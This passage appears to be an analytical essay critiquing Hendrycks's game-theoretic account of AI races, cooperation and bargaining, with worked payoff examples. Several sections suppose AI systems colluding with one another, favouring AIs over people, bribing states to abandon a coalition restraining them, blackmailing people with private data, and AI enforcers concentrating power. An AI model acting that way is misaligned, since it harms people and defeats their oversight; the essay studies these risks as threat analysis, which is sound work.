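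Hendrycks takes the comparison from Dafoe, who applied it to states and nuclear war and credited a textbook on algorithmic game theory. Dafoe also reported a result from a related literature, which Hendrycks leaves out, that two players in a contest use up half of what they compete for. The 33 percent figure comes from a standard auction in which both bidders pay whether or not they win. Suppose each bidder knows what the prize is worth to itself, but knows only that the rival's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A bidder with value *v* should then bid *v*²/2. The average bid is one-sixth, which is a third of the average value of one-half. The 33 percent is therefore an average, and a bidder with the highest possible value would bid half of that value.

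The figure also depends on what the bidders know. If both know that the prize is worth X to each of them, neither can settle on a fixed bid, because the other would bid slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random between 0 and X and pays half of X on average. Hendrycks assumes that the competitors share an understanding of the state of their competition, which seems closer to this case.

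The total danger also depends on whether competitors share one risk or each create their own. Two states on the brink of the same war face a single risk, which may be 33 percent. If two companies separately build unsafe systems, each could cause a disaster, and two independent risks of one-third give a five-in-nine chance of at least one.

The argument is weakest where it treats losing business as nearly as bad as extinction. Hendrycks argues that market pressure may make companies act as if they valued the prize almost as highly as survival, and concludes that they might risk a 33 percent chance of existential catastrophe. But the people who run a company usually survive its bankruptcy. If they thought extinction ten times worse than losing the race, the same expected loss would correspond to a 3.3 percent risk, which is still alarming.

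His warning that real races could exceed the model's figure is more persuasive. Companies may misjudge risks that nobody has seen before, and those that underestimate them will bid the most, so one of those companies is likely to win.

### Armies, flash wars and the autonomous economy

Hendrycks uses the Security Dilemma for military races, without giving payoffs. One of two peaceful nations notices that the other has better weapons and builds up its own. The other responds, and both end up in more danger. He likens this to the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but two nations that want only to be safe are in a Stag Hunt, as with arms budgets.

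The AI race is partly about delegating decisions to AI. A state whose weapons react faster than people can has an advantage over one that waits for human orders, so each state is under pressure to delegate more. Hendrycks gives the example of MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program that, he writes, could answer a cyberattack with one of its own without human approval. States might also advertise automatic retaliation as a deterrent.

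A flash war could follow. In Hendrycks's scenario, several nations have automated defences, each with the reasonable goal of protecting its own country. One system mistakes something harmless for an attack and responds, the others respond in turn, and the war grows faster than people can stop it. Keeping a human in the loop may not help if the human's only role is to carry out the machine's order to retaliate. Suppose five states have such systems, each has a one percent chance per year of a false alarm, and any false alarm sets off the rest. The chance of war is then about 5 percent a year and 63 percent over 20 years. Real systems may have checks that stop most false alarms from spreading, and the risk depends heavily on how good those checks are.

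This part of the argument needs little game theory. The race explains why states would connect such systems to their weapons, but the war then results from a chain of automatic reactions, whatever anyone wants.

The other endpoint, which Hendrycks calls "economic enfeeblement," is gradual. He lists it among the possible consequences of AI races and later describes how it could come about through what he calls an autonomous economy. Each company can keep its human workers or replace them with AI, and those that replace them outcompete the rest. As AI takes over more work, including executive decisions, people lose the ability to steer the economy or to do without AI. He treats keeping human workers as contributing to the common good and replacing them as free riding.

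Automation may well be the dominant strategy for each company, but as the example of the two farmers with better seed showed, a dilemma also requires that all the companies would prefer an economy in which none of them had automated. Hendrycks has to assume that they would. Many owners and customers would probably prefer the automated economy for a long time, until control was already hard to recover. That is a serious danger, but it looks more like a failure of foresight or an injury to workers and the public than like two prisoners who regret their choice. The race also isn't a repeated game in the usual sense. Hendrycks says that turning back becomes harder in every round, and a company that has lost the staff who knew how to do the work can't reverse course to reward a rival for restraint.

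As a remedy, he proposes that states signal restraint, for instance by regulating AI strictly at home, so that others feel able to do the same. But he has just said that each nation does better by escalating, and each company by automating, whatever the others do. If so, a rival's signal would change nothing, as in the tall forest. Signals do help in a Stag Hunt, and they can restart cooperation in a repeated game.

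### Which game is a race?

The answer depends on the numbers, as a hypothetical example shows. Two equally good AI labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both do their safety work, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one skips it, that lab's chance rises to 80 percent. Each lab that skips adds an independent 10 percent risk of a disaster, which would destroy the prize and impose a loss of L on each lab. If both skip, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

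| What the labs do | Your expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 235 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| You alone skip | 72 − 0.1L | 62 | 48.5 | 42 |
| Your rival alone skips | 18 − 0.1L | 8 | −5.5 | −12 |
| Both skip | 40.5 − 0.19L | 21.5 | −4.15 | −16.5 |

If its rival takes care, a lab gains by skipping when 72 − 0.1L is more than 50, or L is below 220. If its rival skips, the lab gains by skipping when L is below 250. Below 220, skipping is dominant and the labs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 220 and 250 there are two equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. Above 250, care is dominant and there is no race.

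Bankruptcy limits L, because a company cannot lose more than it has. The harm to everyone else may be far larger than 250, but the labs leave it out of their calculations unless a court or a regulator makes them count it. Liability for damages, or an insurer that demands precautions, could therefore change which game the labs are playing without changing the technology.

The Attrition model describes a third game. Hendrycks compares it to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In a Prisoner's Dilemma you should defect if your rival does, but in Chicken you should give way, because a crash is worse than losing. The labs would be playing Chicken if two rushed projects were much more dangerous than one. Suppose the risk is 30 percent when both skip, instead of 19. Skipping against a rival who skips is then worthwhile only if L is below 85, while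 skipping against a careful rival is still worthwhile up to 220. If L is between 85 and 220, each lab wants to skip only if the other doesn't. Hendrycks uses both comparisons for companies, but they imply opposite advice for a lab whose rival is certain to cut corners.

It is also uncertain whether a race repeats. Companies release new models every few months, which looks like a series of rounds. If each round offered a new prize of 100 and L were 100, the threat of permanent skipping would sustain care at a weight of only 0.30. That assumes each lab notices at once when the other skips. If noticing took four rounds, the weight would have to be 0.74.

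On the other hand, many people in the field expect one development to matter more than all the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a key issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and warns that officials who feared a rival's victory might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If the labs agreed on when that decisive round would come, each would expect the others to skip safety work then, and cooperation would break down in the round before it and in every earlier round. People who expect a decisive round should therefore expect repetition to encourage less cooperation than people who expect a long series of products.

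### What formal race models derive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled AI races formally well before Hendrycks's book. Hendrycks cites it in the references for his governance chapter, but not in those for Chapter 7. In the model, any number of teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, so the "enmity" *e* measures how much it minds losing.

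When a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, each small cut in safety slightly raises its chance of winning but adds a little risk to the cases it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The formulas for teams that know only their own capability, or everyone's, are longer. With μ set at 2, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

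| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always helps, and in this case having fewer teams does too. If *e* is 0, no team races, and if capability hardly matters (μ close to 0), every team abandons safety. The Attrition model's single figure of one-third does not show this range.

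Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance was always safest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a more mixed result for states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn about one another may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and give up a great deal of safety. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public knowledge safer than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead nearly decides the outcome.

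Both papers are about knowledge of capabilities, but tit-for-tat requires knowing how a rival has behaved, such as whether it ran its safety tests. Restraint becomes easier if an inspector reveals that a rival has kept its promise, but it may become harder if the inspector reveals that the rival is only a month behind.

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) emphasizes speed. A careful team spends resources on precautions and advances at speed 1, while a reckless team advances at a higher speed *s*. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) restates the model as a two-player race over multiple rounds, in which a team that never takes precautions loses all its gains with probability *p*.

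Suppose that the final prize is much larger than everything the teams earn on the way, and that a reckless team always beats a careful one to it. Suppose also that teams care about their winnings per round, so a faster team gains by collecting sooner. Two careful teams then do better than two reckless ones if *p* is more than 1 − 1/*s*, but both teams being careful is an equilibrium only if *p* is more than 1 − 1/(2*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are one-third and two-thirds. Below one-third, the teams do better if both are reckless, and a rule that slowed them down would leave them worse off. Between the thresholds they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above two-thirds they are in a Stag Hunt. The disaster in this model harms only those who took the risk, and the case for regulation would be stronger if it also harmed others.

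In both models the teams choose once how careful to be. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. Their model is closer to a race in which positions change. A trailing state that is either not very capable or not very hostile to the leader holds back unless it catches up. One that is close behind and very hostile neglects safety, so the shared danger falls if it catches up. The two-lab example shows why. If a lab's chance of winning against a careful rival is 20 percent with care and 50 percent without, skipping care is worthwhile up to an L of 250. If its chances are 2 percent and 5 percent, skipping is worthwhile only up to 25. A leader whose chance would rise only from 90 to 95 percent has no reason to skip.

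People in a laboratory seem to respond similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants played a two-player race, and its title states the main result.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous, because states may use technology they would otherwise have left alone. In the two-lab example, with L at 300, nobody skips when skipping carries a 10 percent risk. If engineers cut that risk to 1 percent, skipping becomes the dominant strategy, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to almost 2 percent. Further improvements then reduce it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related conclusion from a 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh. Two firms will race perpetually if the common hazard is low but not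 if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is the advantage of winning. If W were 0, a country that raced would add risk and gain nothing, so even a self-interested country would prefer the moratorium. As W grows, racing becomes more attractive, especially for a country that can speed up a lot by racing. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI race is inevitable is about the size of W, which nobody has been able to measure.

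### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, a choice that can be compared with these games. The news site Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was unconditional restraint, which earns the lowest payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma if rivals press on. The new rule matches the case of the leader who has little to gain by skipping. But the change fits a Stag Hunt equally well, because a company that expects its rivals to race would drop the pledge in that game too.

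In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which the news agency ANI described in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026). Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

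Calls for a slower pace are weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, even a company that intends to race has reason to call for restraint, since it benefits if its rivals slow down. Commitments that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's reply look like the opening of a tit-for-tat match, with one company cooperating first and the other copying it. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and it may bring benefits such as a better reputation with regulators, so a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma might do it too.

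The evaluators could still change the game if they report what they see. Companies would discover sooner that a rival has cut its safety work, which made cooperation much easier to sustain in the two-lab example. The reports could also reveal how close the competitors are, which raises the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model to the White House accord of late September. The model separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. An accord that only improves each company's internal controls may lower the risk of a given project, but the contest for the prize would remain, so companies might still use the extra safety to go faster.

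If a company had good evidence that its main rivals had slowed down, it would slow down too in a Stag Hunt but use the opportunity to pull ahead in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. No company had faced that choice by early October 2026, because the pledges covered evaluators and not the pace of development. The companies' conduct in 2026 is therefore compatible with either game, and with a repeated dilemma in which they have only begun to watch each other.

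## What can sustain cooperation, and when does cooperation among AIs harm people?

Companies that can watch one another still need a reason to hold back. Hendrycks next considers what could give them one, and whether the same things would make AI systems cooperate. He wants the companies to cooperate more, and his example is a clause in OpenAI's charter. The company promises that if a safety-conscious developer comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people can), it will stop competing with that developer and help it instead. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so the promise is reliable only if the company has good reasons to keep it.

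He is more wary of cooperation among AIs. He wants them to cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas, but argues that the mechanisms that lead them to cooperate could also turn them against people. The Center for AI Safety writes in *Cooperation*, its online summary of these pages, that making AIs cooperative is "not an unalloyed good".

### Nowak's five rules

Hendrycks discusses five mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, a list he credits to the biologist Martin Nowak. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) treats cooperation as taking on a cost so that someone else gets a benefit. Suppose the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. Two cooperators each end up with 2, and two defectors with nothing. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Each player is 1 better off defecting whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If everyone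 meets at random and the more successful type leaves more copies, cooperators die out.

Nowak calls something a mechanism if it changes who meets whom, or what they know about each other, enough to reverse that result. He derives a rule for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the rule requires | With benefit 3 and cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Chance of meeting again greater than cost ÷ benefit | Above 1/3 |
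| Indirect reciprocity | Chance of knowing someone's reputation greater than cost ÷ benefit | Above 1/3 |
| Group selection | Benefit ÷ cost greater than 1 + (maximum group size ÷ number of groups) | Maximum size below twice the number of groups |
| Kin selection | Relatedness greater than cost ÷ benefit | Above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | Benefit ÷ cost greater than the number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours |

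Hendrycks states the first four rules correctly. He replaces network reciprocity with institutions, for which he gives no rule. Two of his payoff tables contain errors. The group selection table has benefit plus cost where Nowak has benefit minus cost, an error that would make universal cooperation stable whatever the numbers. The direct reciprocity table lacks a pair of brackets, so two cooperators seem to earn less the longer they know each other.

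### Returning favours

In direct reciprocity, as in the repeated game, one agent helps another because it expects help in return. Hendrycks cites trees and fungi that exchange sugars and nutrients, and chimpanzees that groom one another. Among people, his main example is trade. If Alice trades her wine for Bob's cheese, each has a selfish reason to want the other to do well.

Nowak finds the threshold by comparing tit-for-tat with constant defection, much as Alice weighed one confession against the later rounds. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the two strategies do equally well when the chance of another round is one in three, because giving up 1 now brings a one-in-three chance of getting 3 back. As in the prisoners' repeated game, a chance above the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation.

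Hendrycks fears that AIs will come to prefer one another as partners. A person might take hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds, so helping people might not be worthwhile. Under the rule, if what people give back is worth 1.5 to an AI instead of 3, the AI needs a two-in-three chance of meeting them again to justify helping them. If it is worth less than 1, no chance is high enough.

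This harm doesn't require AIs to see one another as members of the same group, because it depends only on what people can offer. But an AI with better partners would drop people only if they gave back too little, or if serving them used up time or computing power that could bring a greater return elsewhere. The argument also assumes that the AI helps people for the sake of a return. If engineers had succeeded in building an AI that simply wanted to serve people, it wouldn't track what they gave back.

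He also worries that AIs will offer favours to some people at the expense of the rest. He imagines that an autonomous AI causes a catastrophe and the world's governments agree to rein in such systems. The AIs then promise rewards to any state that protects them. He compares this to a coup, in which plotters reward the first of their enemies to change sides, and each defection makes the next more likely.

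A hypothetical example shows how such a coalition could collapse. Suppose that a state in the coalition gets 10 if the coalition wins and nothing if it loses, and that the AIs offer it a reward worth 4 for leaving, whichever side wins. The state should stay as long as it thinks the coalition has more than a 40 percent chance of winning. If that chance starts at 95 percent and falls by 15 points with each departure, the coalition can survive three departures but not a fourth. As in the Stag Hunt, each state's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so early proof that the others are staying could hold the coalition together. The AIs can use this strategy without any loyalty to one another, as long as they have something to offer and a reputation for keeping their word.

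### Reputation, blackmail and ruthlessness

In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps others gains a good reputation, which makes third parties more willing to help it. Hendrycks describes cleaner fish, which can either eat the parasites on larger fish or cheat by eating the mucus. The larger fish cooperate more with cleaners that have a good record. People gossip and read reviews to learn about others' reputations, and AIs might score one another.

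In Nowak's model, a cooperator helps everyone except those it knows to be defectors. If cooperators know a partner's reputation half the time, a defector among them gets the benefit of 3 only in the other half. It averages 1.5, less than the 2 a cooperator earns among cooperators. If they know only a quarter of the time, the defector averages 2.25 and does better. Nowak warns that reputations in this model are simply good or bad. When he wrote, nobody had worked out an exact analysis of graded reputations, or of cases where people disagree about someone's reputation. The one-in-three threshold is therefore only a rough guide to how well a real scoring system would work.

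Hendrycks sees two ways reputation could harm people. An AI could threaten to publish someone's secrets unless they did as it asked. AIs might also cultivate a reputation for ruthlessness, which can deter opponents as it does in war.

A single AI could cause either harm without cooperating with other AIs. For example, an AI with access to someone's private messages could blackmail that person. Better information would not necessarily help, because it would make false rumours less credible but threats to reveal something true more frightening.

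Nowak's model doesn't include ruthlessness, because a bad reputation there can only reduce the help an agent receives. Ruthlessness works through threats. Suppose an AI demands something worth 2 and threatens harm worth 5. A victim who considers only this encounter should give in if the chance that the AI will carry out the threat is above 40 percent, and a record of carrying out threats can raise the victim's estimate past that point. The AI must also be able to do the harm and get away with it. Limiting its access to private data and dangerous tools is therefore the obvious protection, while making it less cooperative towards other AIs would do nothing.

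### Groups

In group selection, a group with many cooperators may outcompete a group with few, even though defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed group. Hendrycks illustrates this with armies, in which a coward is more likely to survive a battle than a brave comrade, but an army of cowards tends to lose. His example from nature is chimpanzees, which cooperate within their group and kill members of others, though he notes that biologists dispute most proposed cases of group selection.

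In Nowak's version, groups of cooperators grow faster and split in two more often, and each time a group splits, another disappears. With 100 groups, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation can spread if no group has more than about 200 members. Migration raises the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation to spread by the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime. In this example, two migrants per group are enough to stop cooperation from spreading, however small the groups are.

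Hendrycks applies the mechanism to a future in which AIs run most companies. Companies whose AIs work well together would survive, and the others would run out of money. The migration result suggests a limit he doesn't discuss. If companies readily copied one another's AIs, they would hardly be separate groups, and competition between them would do little to favour AIs that work well together.

He then warns that AIs may favour their own group and become hostile to outsiders, and that they are likely to count other AIs as insiders and people as outsiders. The model supports the favouritism but not the hostility. Its cooperators help only members of their own group, but no group attacks another, and a group loses out by growing more slowly. Chimpanzees are violent because killing rivals can win them territory, and AIs would need some similar gain from hurting outsiders to become hostile.

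The model also doesn't put all the AIs on one side, since in Hendrycks's example one AI company competes with another. A company where people and AIs worked together would be a group too. AIs would be hostile to people in general only if they treated "AI" as the group that matters, and he gives no evidence that they would. People could still lose without any hostility if companies run entirely by AIs outcompeted mixed ones and came to control what people need.

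### Relatives and copies

Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Full siblings have a relatedness of one-half, so helping a sibling is worthwhile when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. First cousins have a relatedness of one-eighth, so a cousin has to gain more than eight times what the helper loses. Hendrycks cites ants, bees and naked mole rats, whose workers give up having offspring to support a colony of close relatives.

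An AI might make backups or variants of itself. If an exact copy counts as having a relatedness of 1, helping it is worthwhile whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. Hendrycks expects this to lead to nepotism, as when executives hire their unqualified children. AIs might share computing power with their variants and leave people without it.

Nowak derives the rule in two ways. In one, each player counts a relative's payoff as partly its own. In the other, individuals meet relatives who behave as they do in some encounters and random members of the population in the rest. If half of all encounters are with relatives, helpers average ½ × 3 − 1, or 0.5, more per encounter than non-helpers, however common helpers are.

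In the second version, helpers don't need to recognise anyone. They help everybody they meet, including any person who turns up among them. Copies of one AI that mostly dealt with one another might become cooperative in this way without harming outsiders. Nepotism also requires AIs to tell copies from strangers and treat them differently. Telling them apart may not be difficult for software, since an AI could ask its partner which model it was. Developers could make it harder by hiding that information where AIs don't need it.

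Hendrycks also writes that AIs may become less inclined to cooperate with people as the differences between them grow. Hamilton's rule, as biologists call the kin selection rule, doesn't imply this. If people share no copied code with an AI, their relatedness to it is already zero, so the rule gives the AI no reason to help them, however much the differences grow. If AIs did become less helpful as they advanced, reciprocity would be the likelier explanation, because people would have less to offer in return.

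Group and kin selection also overlap, though they have separate headings. Nowak shows that his table for group selection has the same structure as one of his tables for kin selection if relatedness is set to the number of groups divided by the sum of the number of groups and the maximum group size. A population of 100 groups of up to 100 members therefore behaves like a population of siblings, whose relatedness is one half. In these models, group and kin selection are closer to one reason for expecting AIs to favour their own than to two independent ones.

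People's moral feelings may come from the same sources. In a boxed note, Hendrycks presents Oliver Scott Curry's theory of "morality as cooperation", which traces family duty to kin selection, gratitude and revenge to reciprocity, and respect for property to the need to settle conflicts with little loss. If the theory is right, loyalty to one's own side is part of human morality. An AI that learned its morals from people might then learn some favouritism as well as fairness, although it would have human ideas of who belongs to the group.

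### The rule that the book leaves out

Network reciprocity, the mechanism Hendrycks omits, can sustain cooperation among individuals who deal only with their neighbours. A cooperator bears the cost once for each neighbour, and each neighbour gets the benefit. When an individual dies, its neighbours compete for the empty place, and the more successful ones are more likely to fill it. Cooperators can survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another. If the benefit is 5 and the cost is 1, they can survive with up to four neighbours each.

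Cooperators in this model don't need memory or any knowledge of others' reputation or ancestry. They help their neighbours whoever they are, which makes this mechanism the hardest to turn against people. People would lose out only if they had no place in the network. The mechanism is also of practical interest because the designers of a system with many AIs can often decide which of them deal with which. The mathematics assumes a large population in which success has only a small effect on survival, so designers couldn't rely on the exact threshold, but giving each AI a few regular partners may still be useful.

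*Human cooperation* (2013), a later paper with Nowak as corresponding author, defines a mechanism as an "interaction structure" that can cause selection to favour cooperation, and distinguishes mechanisms from behaviours that themselves need an evolutionary explanation. Law enforcement by institutions seems to be one of these behaviours. Police and inspectors cost money, and each citizen would rather that others paid, so an institution has to solve the collective action problem of providing enforcement before it can solve any others. The fishers of Alanya solved it because each had his own reason to guard his turn at a good site.

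The substitution changes the argument because the other four mechanisms suggest how cooperation could arise among AIs without anyone intending it, whereas people would have to build institutions. Including institutions suits a textbook meant to give practical advice, but Nowak's work isn't evidence that they would arise among AIs on their own.

### What an enforcer can do

Hendrycks defines an institution as a large, deliberately designed and publicly recognised structure with a central logic. Governments, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency qualify, but customs like marriage don't. He models an institution as a Leviathan, a power strong enough to control everyone else, using an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker.

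In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker (2011) calls the problem the Pacifist's Dilemma. He says his numbers are arbitrary. The table shows only your own payoffs.

| | The other side is peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You are peaceful** | 5 | −100 |
| **You attack** | 10 | −50 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each loses 50. Pinker proposes that a government impose a penalty three times as large as the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. That gain is 5, so the penalty is 15, and the victor's payoff falls from 10 to −5. Each side then does better by staying peaceful if the other does.

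A penalty of 15 in both columns, however, doesn't remove the fear of being attacked. A side that fights back ends with −65, which is still better than the −100 it gets if it doesn't, so war remains an equilibrium. Peace is the better choice only for a side that is more than about 78 percent sure the other won't attack. To make peace dominant, the penalty has to be above 50. Hendrycks makes peace dominant by setting the penalty at 15 for attacking a peaceful opponent and 200 for taking part in a war. He doesn't explain the difference, and the larger penalty would be harsh on a side that was only defending itself.

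His table for the situation without a Leviathan also differs from Pinker's. It gives each side 105 for mutual peace, which includes profits from trade. Pinker treats trade as a separate remedy, and Hendrycks seems to have started from the payoffs for that remedy. With 105 for peace, attacking is no longer dominant, and a side should be peaceful if it is more than about 34 percent sure that the other will be. His Leviathan then appears to lower each side's payoff for peace by 100 by removing the profits from trade, which he can't have intended. With these numbers, trade does more for peace than a uniform penalty of 15.

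Pinker's historical evidence is more useful than the invented payoffs in the table. He reports that the rate of violent death fell about fivefold when the first states took control of tribes, and that homicide in Europe fell about thirtyfold as kingdoms consolidated law enforcement. He adds that governments can also do harm. A ruler who punishes peaceful and violent people alike can cause as much harm as he prevents. If that punishment subtracted 15 from all four payoffs, attacking would be just as attractive as before and everyone would be worse off.

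Hendrycks hopes that laws and international agreements can reduce the pressure on companies and countries to cut corners on AI safety. No higher authority can enforce such agreements among states, so he relies on other states to punish violators by cutting trade or imposing sanctions, and to reward those that comply. Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, which tempts each to leave the job to the others. Pinker calls world government a fantasy, but he finds that countries are less likely to go to war when they belong to international organisations or host peacekeepers. This is evidence that weak institutions can help, but it concerns war, and an invasion is far harder to hide than a shortened safety test.

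Hendrycks acknowledges that institutions fail through corruption, free riding and inefficiency, and adds that advanced AIs might exploit them in ways people couldn't detect. He also doubts that people alone could restrain AIs bent on dominating them. He therefore suggests an AI Leviathan, in which AIs keep selfish AIs in check. The proposal depends on the cooperation he warns about, because AIs that can work together to overpower a rival could use the same ability against people. He recognizes that the enforcers could collude, or that power could become concentrated in a few AIs at the top.

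Enforcers that were all copies of one model might coordinate easily, but they would also be the most likely to collude and would share any flaws. Enforcers from rival developers might watch one another more closely but would probably be slower to act together. Hendrycks asks that people's relationship with the AI Leviathan be "symbiotic and transparent", but doesn't say how people could insist on this once it was stronger than they were. Before coming to depend on the Leviathan, they would have to settle the terms and make sure they kept control of something it needed.

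## Why might rational parties fight when a bargain would suit both?

Even without an enforcer, two sides in a dispute have good reason to bargain, because fighting uses up something they could have shared. Yet wars and lawsuits are common. Hendrycks explains them with five factors from bargaining theory that can make a bargain fail, and adds inequality from outside the theory.

Hendrycks opens with an example in which a customer trips in a shop and sues the owner for $40,000. She has a 60 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. She expects to gain $14,000 from a trial and the owner expects to lose $34,000, so any settlement between those figures suits both. Hendrycks uses the case to show that conflict can be rational. But it shows only that each side should refuse an offer outside the range, not why they would fail to agree on one inside it.

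Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that most accounts of war don't explain why the two sides fail to reach a bargain both would prefer. Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs A 0.10 and B 0.15. A expects 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 from fighting, so it should accept any larger share. B expects 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so it should let A have anything less than 0.75. Both sides therefore do better than war if A gets a share between 0.50 and 0.75. The width of this bargaining range equals the two sides' combined costs, so the range exists as long as fighting costs something. The result assumes that the sides agree on the odds, do not enjoy gambling and can divide the territory as they like.

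Hendrycks expects automated armies to make war easier to start, because politicians would face less public anger over lives lost. He doesn't put this into the model, but if automation cut the costs of war to 0.02 and 0.03, the bargaining range would shrink to shares between 0.58 and 0.63. A bargain would still exist, but a first-strike advantage or a misjudgement one-fifth as large as before would be enough to rule it out.

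### Power shifts

A bargain can fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it later, which theorists call a commitment problem. Hendrycks begins with a rising power that cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. According to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

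Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how large a shift in power must be for bargaining to fail. In his model, war destroys a share *d* of what is in dispute, and the winner keeps the rest for good. If both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, bargaining fails when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is 0.4 this year and 0.4 + Δ from next year on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total every year. If it waits, the rising state can insist on the (0.4 + Δ) × 0.8 it could then expect to win by force, which leaves the declining state at most 0.68 − 0.8Δ. That is less than 0.48 if Δ is above 0.25, so peace is possible if the rising state's chance grows to 0.6 but not if it grows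 to 0.7.

The speed of the rise also matters. If each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, the threshold for a one-year jump is about 0.32. A rise of 0.5 in a single year would then lead to war, but the same rise spread evenly over five years would never meet Powell's condition.

Hendrycks argues that AI could cause such shifts, and that uncertainty about how strong AI will make a rival could itself be a reason to strike early. He suggests that the United States may doubt the value of an agreement with China on AI regulation if it expects China to overtake it militarily. He offers these as illustrations and gives no threshold. Under Powell's condition, if war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. This suggests that no shift in power could justify an all-out war between nuclear states.

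A rising state can also reduce the danger by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals take territory as compensation. Fearon notes that the rising state may gain by doing this. A leading AI state could share access to its models or limit its computing power, provided that its rivals could verify it had done so.

### First strikes

Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did, with the same costs as before. A can expect 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 from a surprise attack, so it won't accept less. B would win with probability 0.55 by striking first and can expect 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40, so it will concede at most 0.60, and no share satisfies both. If they agreed on 0.62 for A, each would do better by breaking the agreement first, although both would prefer keeping it to an ordinary war with A's chances at 0.6.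 In general, no bargain holds if the gap between A's two chances of winning, here 0.30, is larger than the total cost of war, here 0.25.

Hendrycks's payoff table for a first-strike advantage is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeating the game wouldn't encourage restraint, because a side that loses everything in the first attack cannot retaliate later. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is also a kind of power shift, since a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first.

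Hendrycks also counts lower costs for the attacker as a first-strike advantage that creates a commitment problem. Fearon finds that these lower costs narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept but don't create a commitment problem.

Hendrycks writes that AI could create first-strike advantages through cyberattacks on a rival's infrastructure. He adds that a country with a sudden lead in AI might attack before others caught up, though that is better described as a power shift, since the leader expects to lose its edge. He proposes making defence stronger than attack, which could make a bargain stable again. If better defences changed A's chances to 0.70 and 0.50, for instance, shares between 0.60 and 0.65 would be stable. But his example, an off-switch in every advanced AI, doesn't fit, because it would let people stop their own system but do little to help them survive someone else's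 surprise attack.

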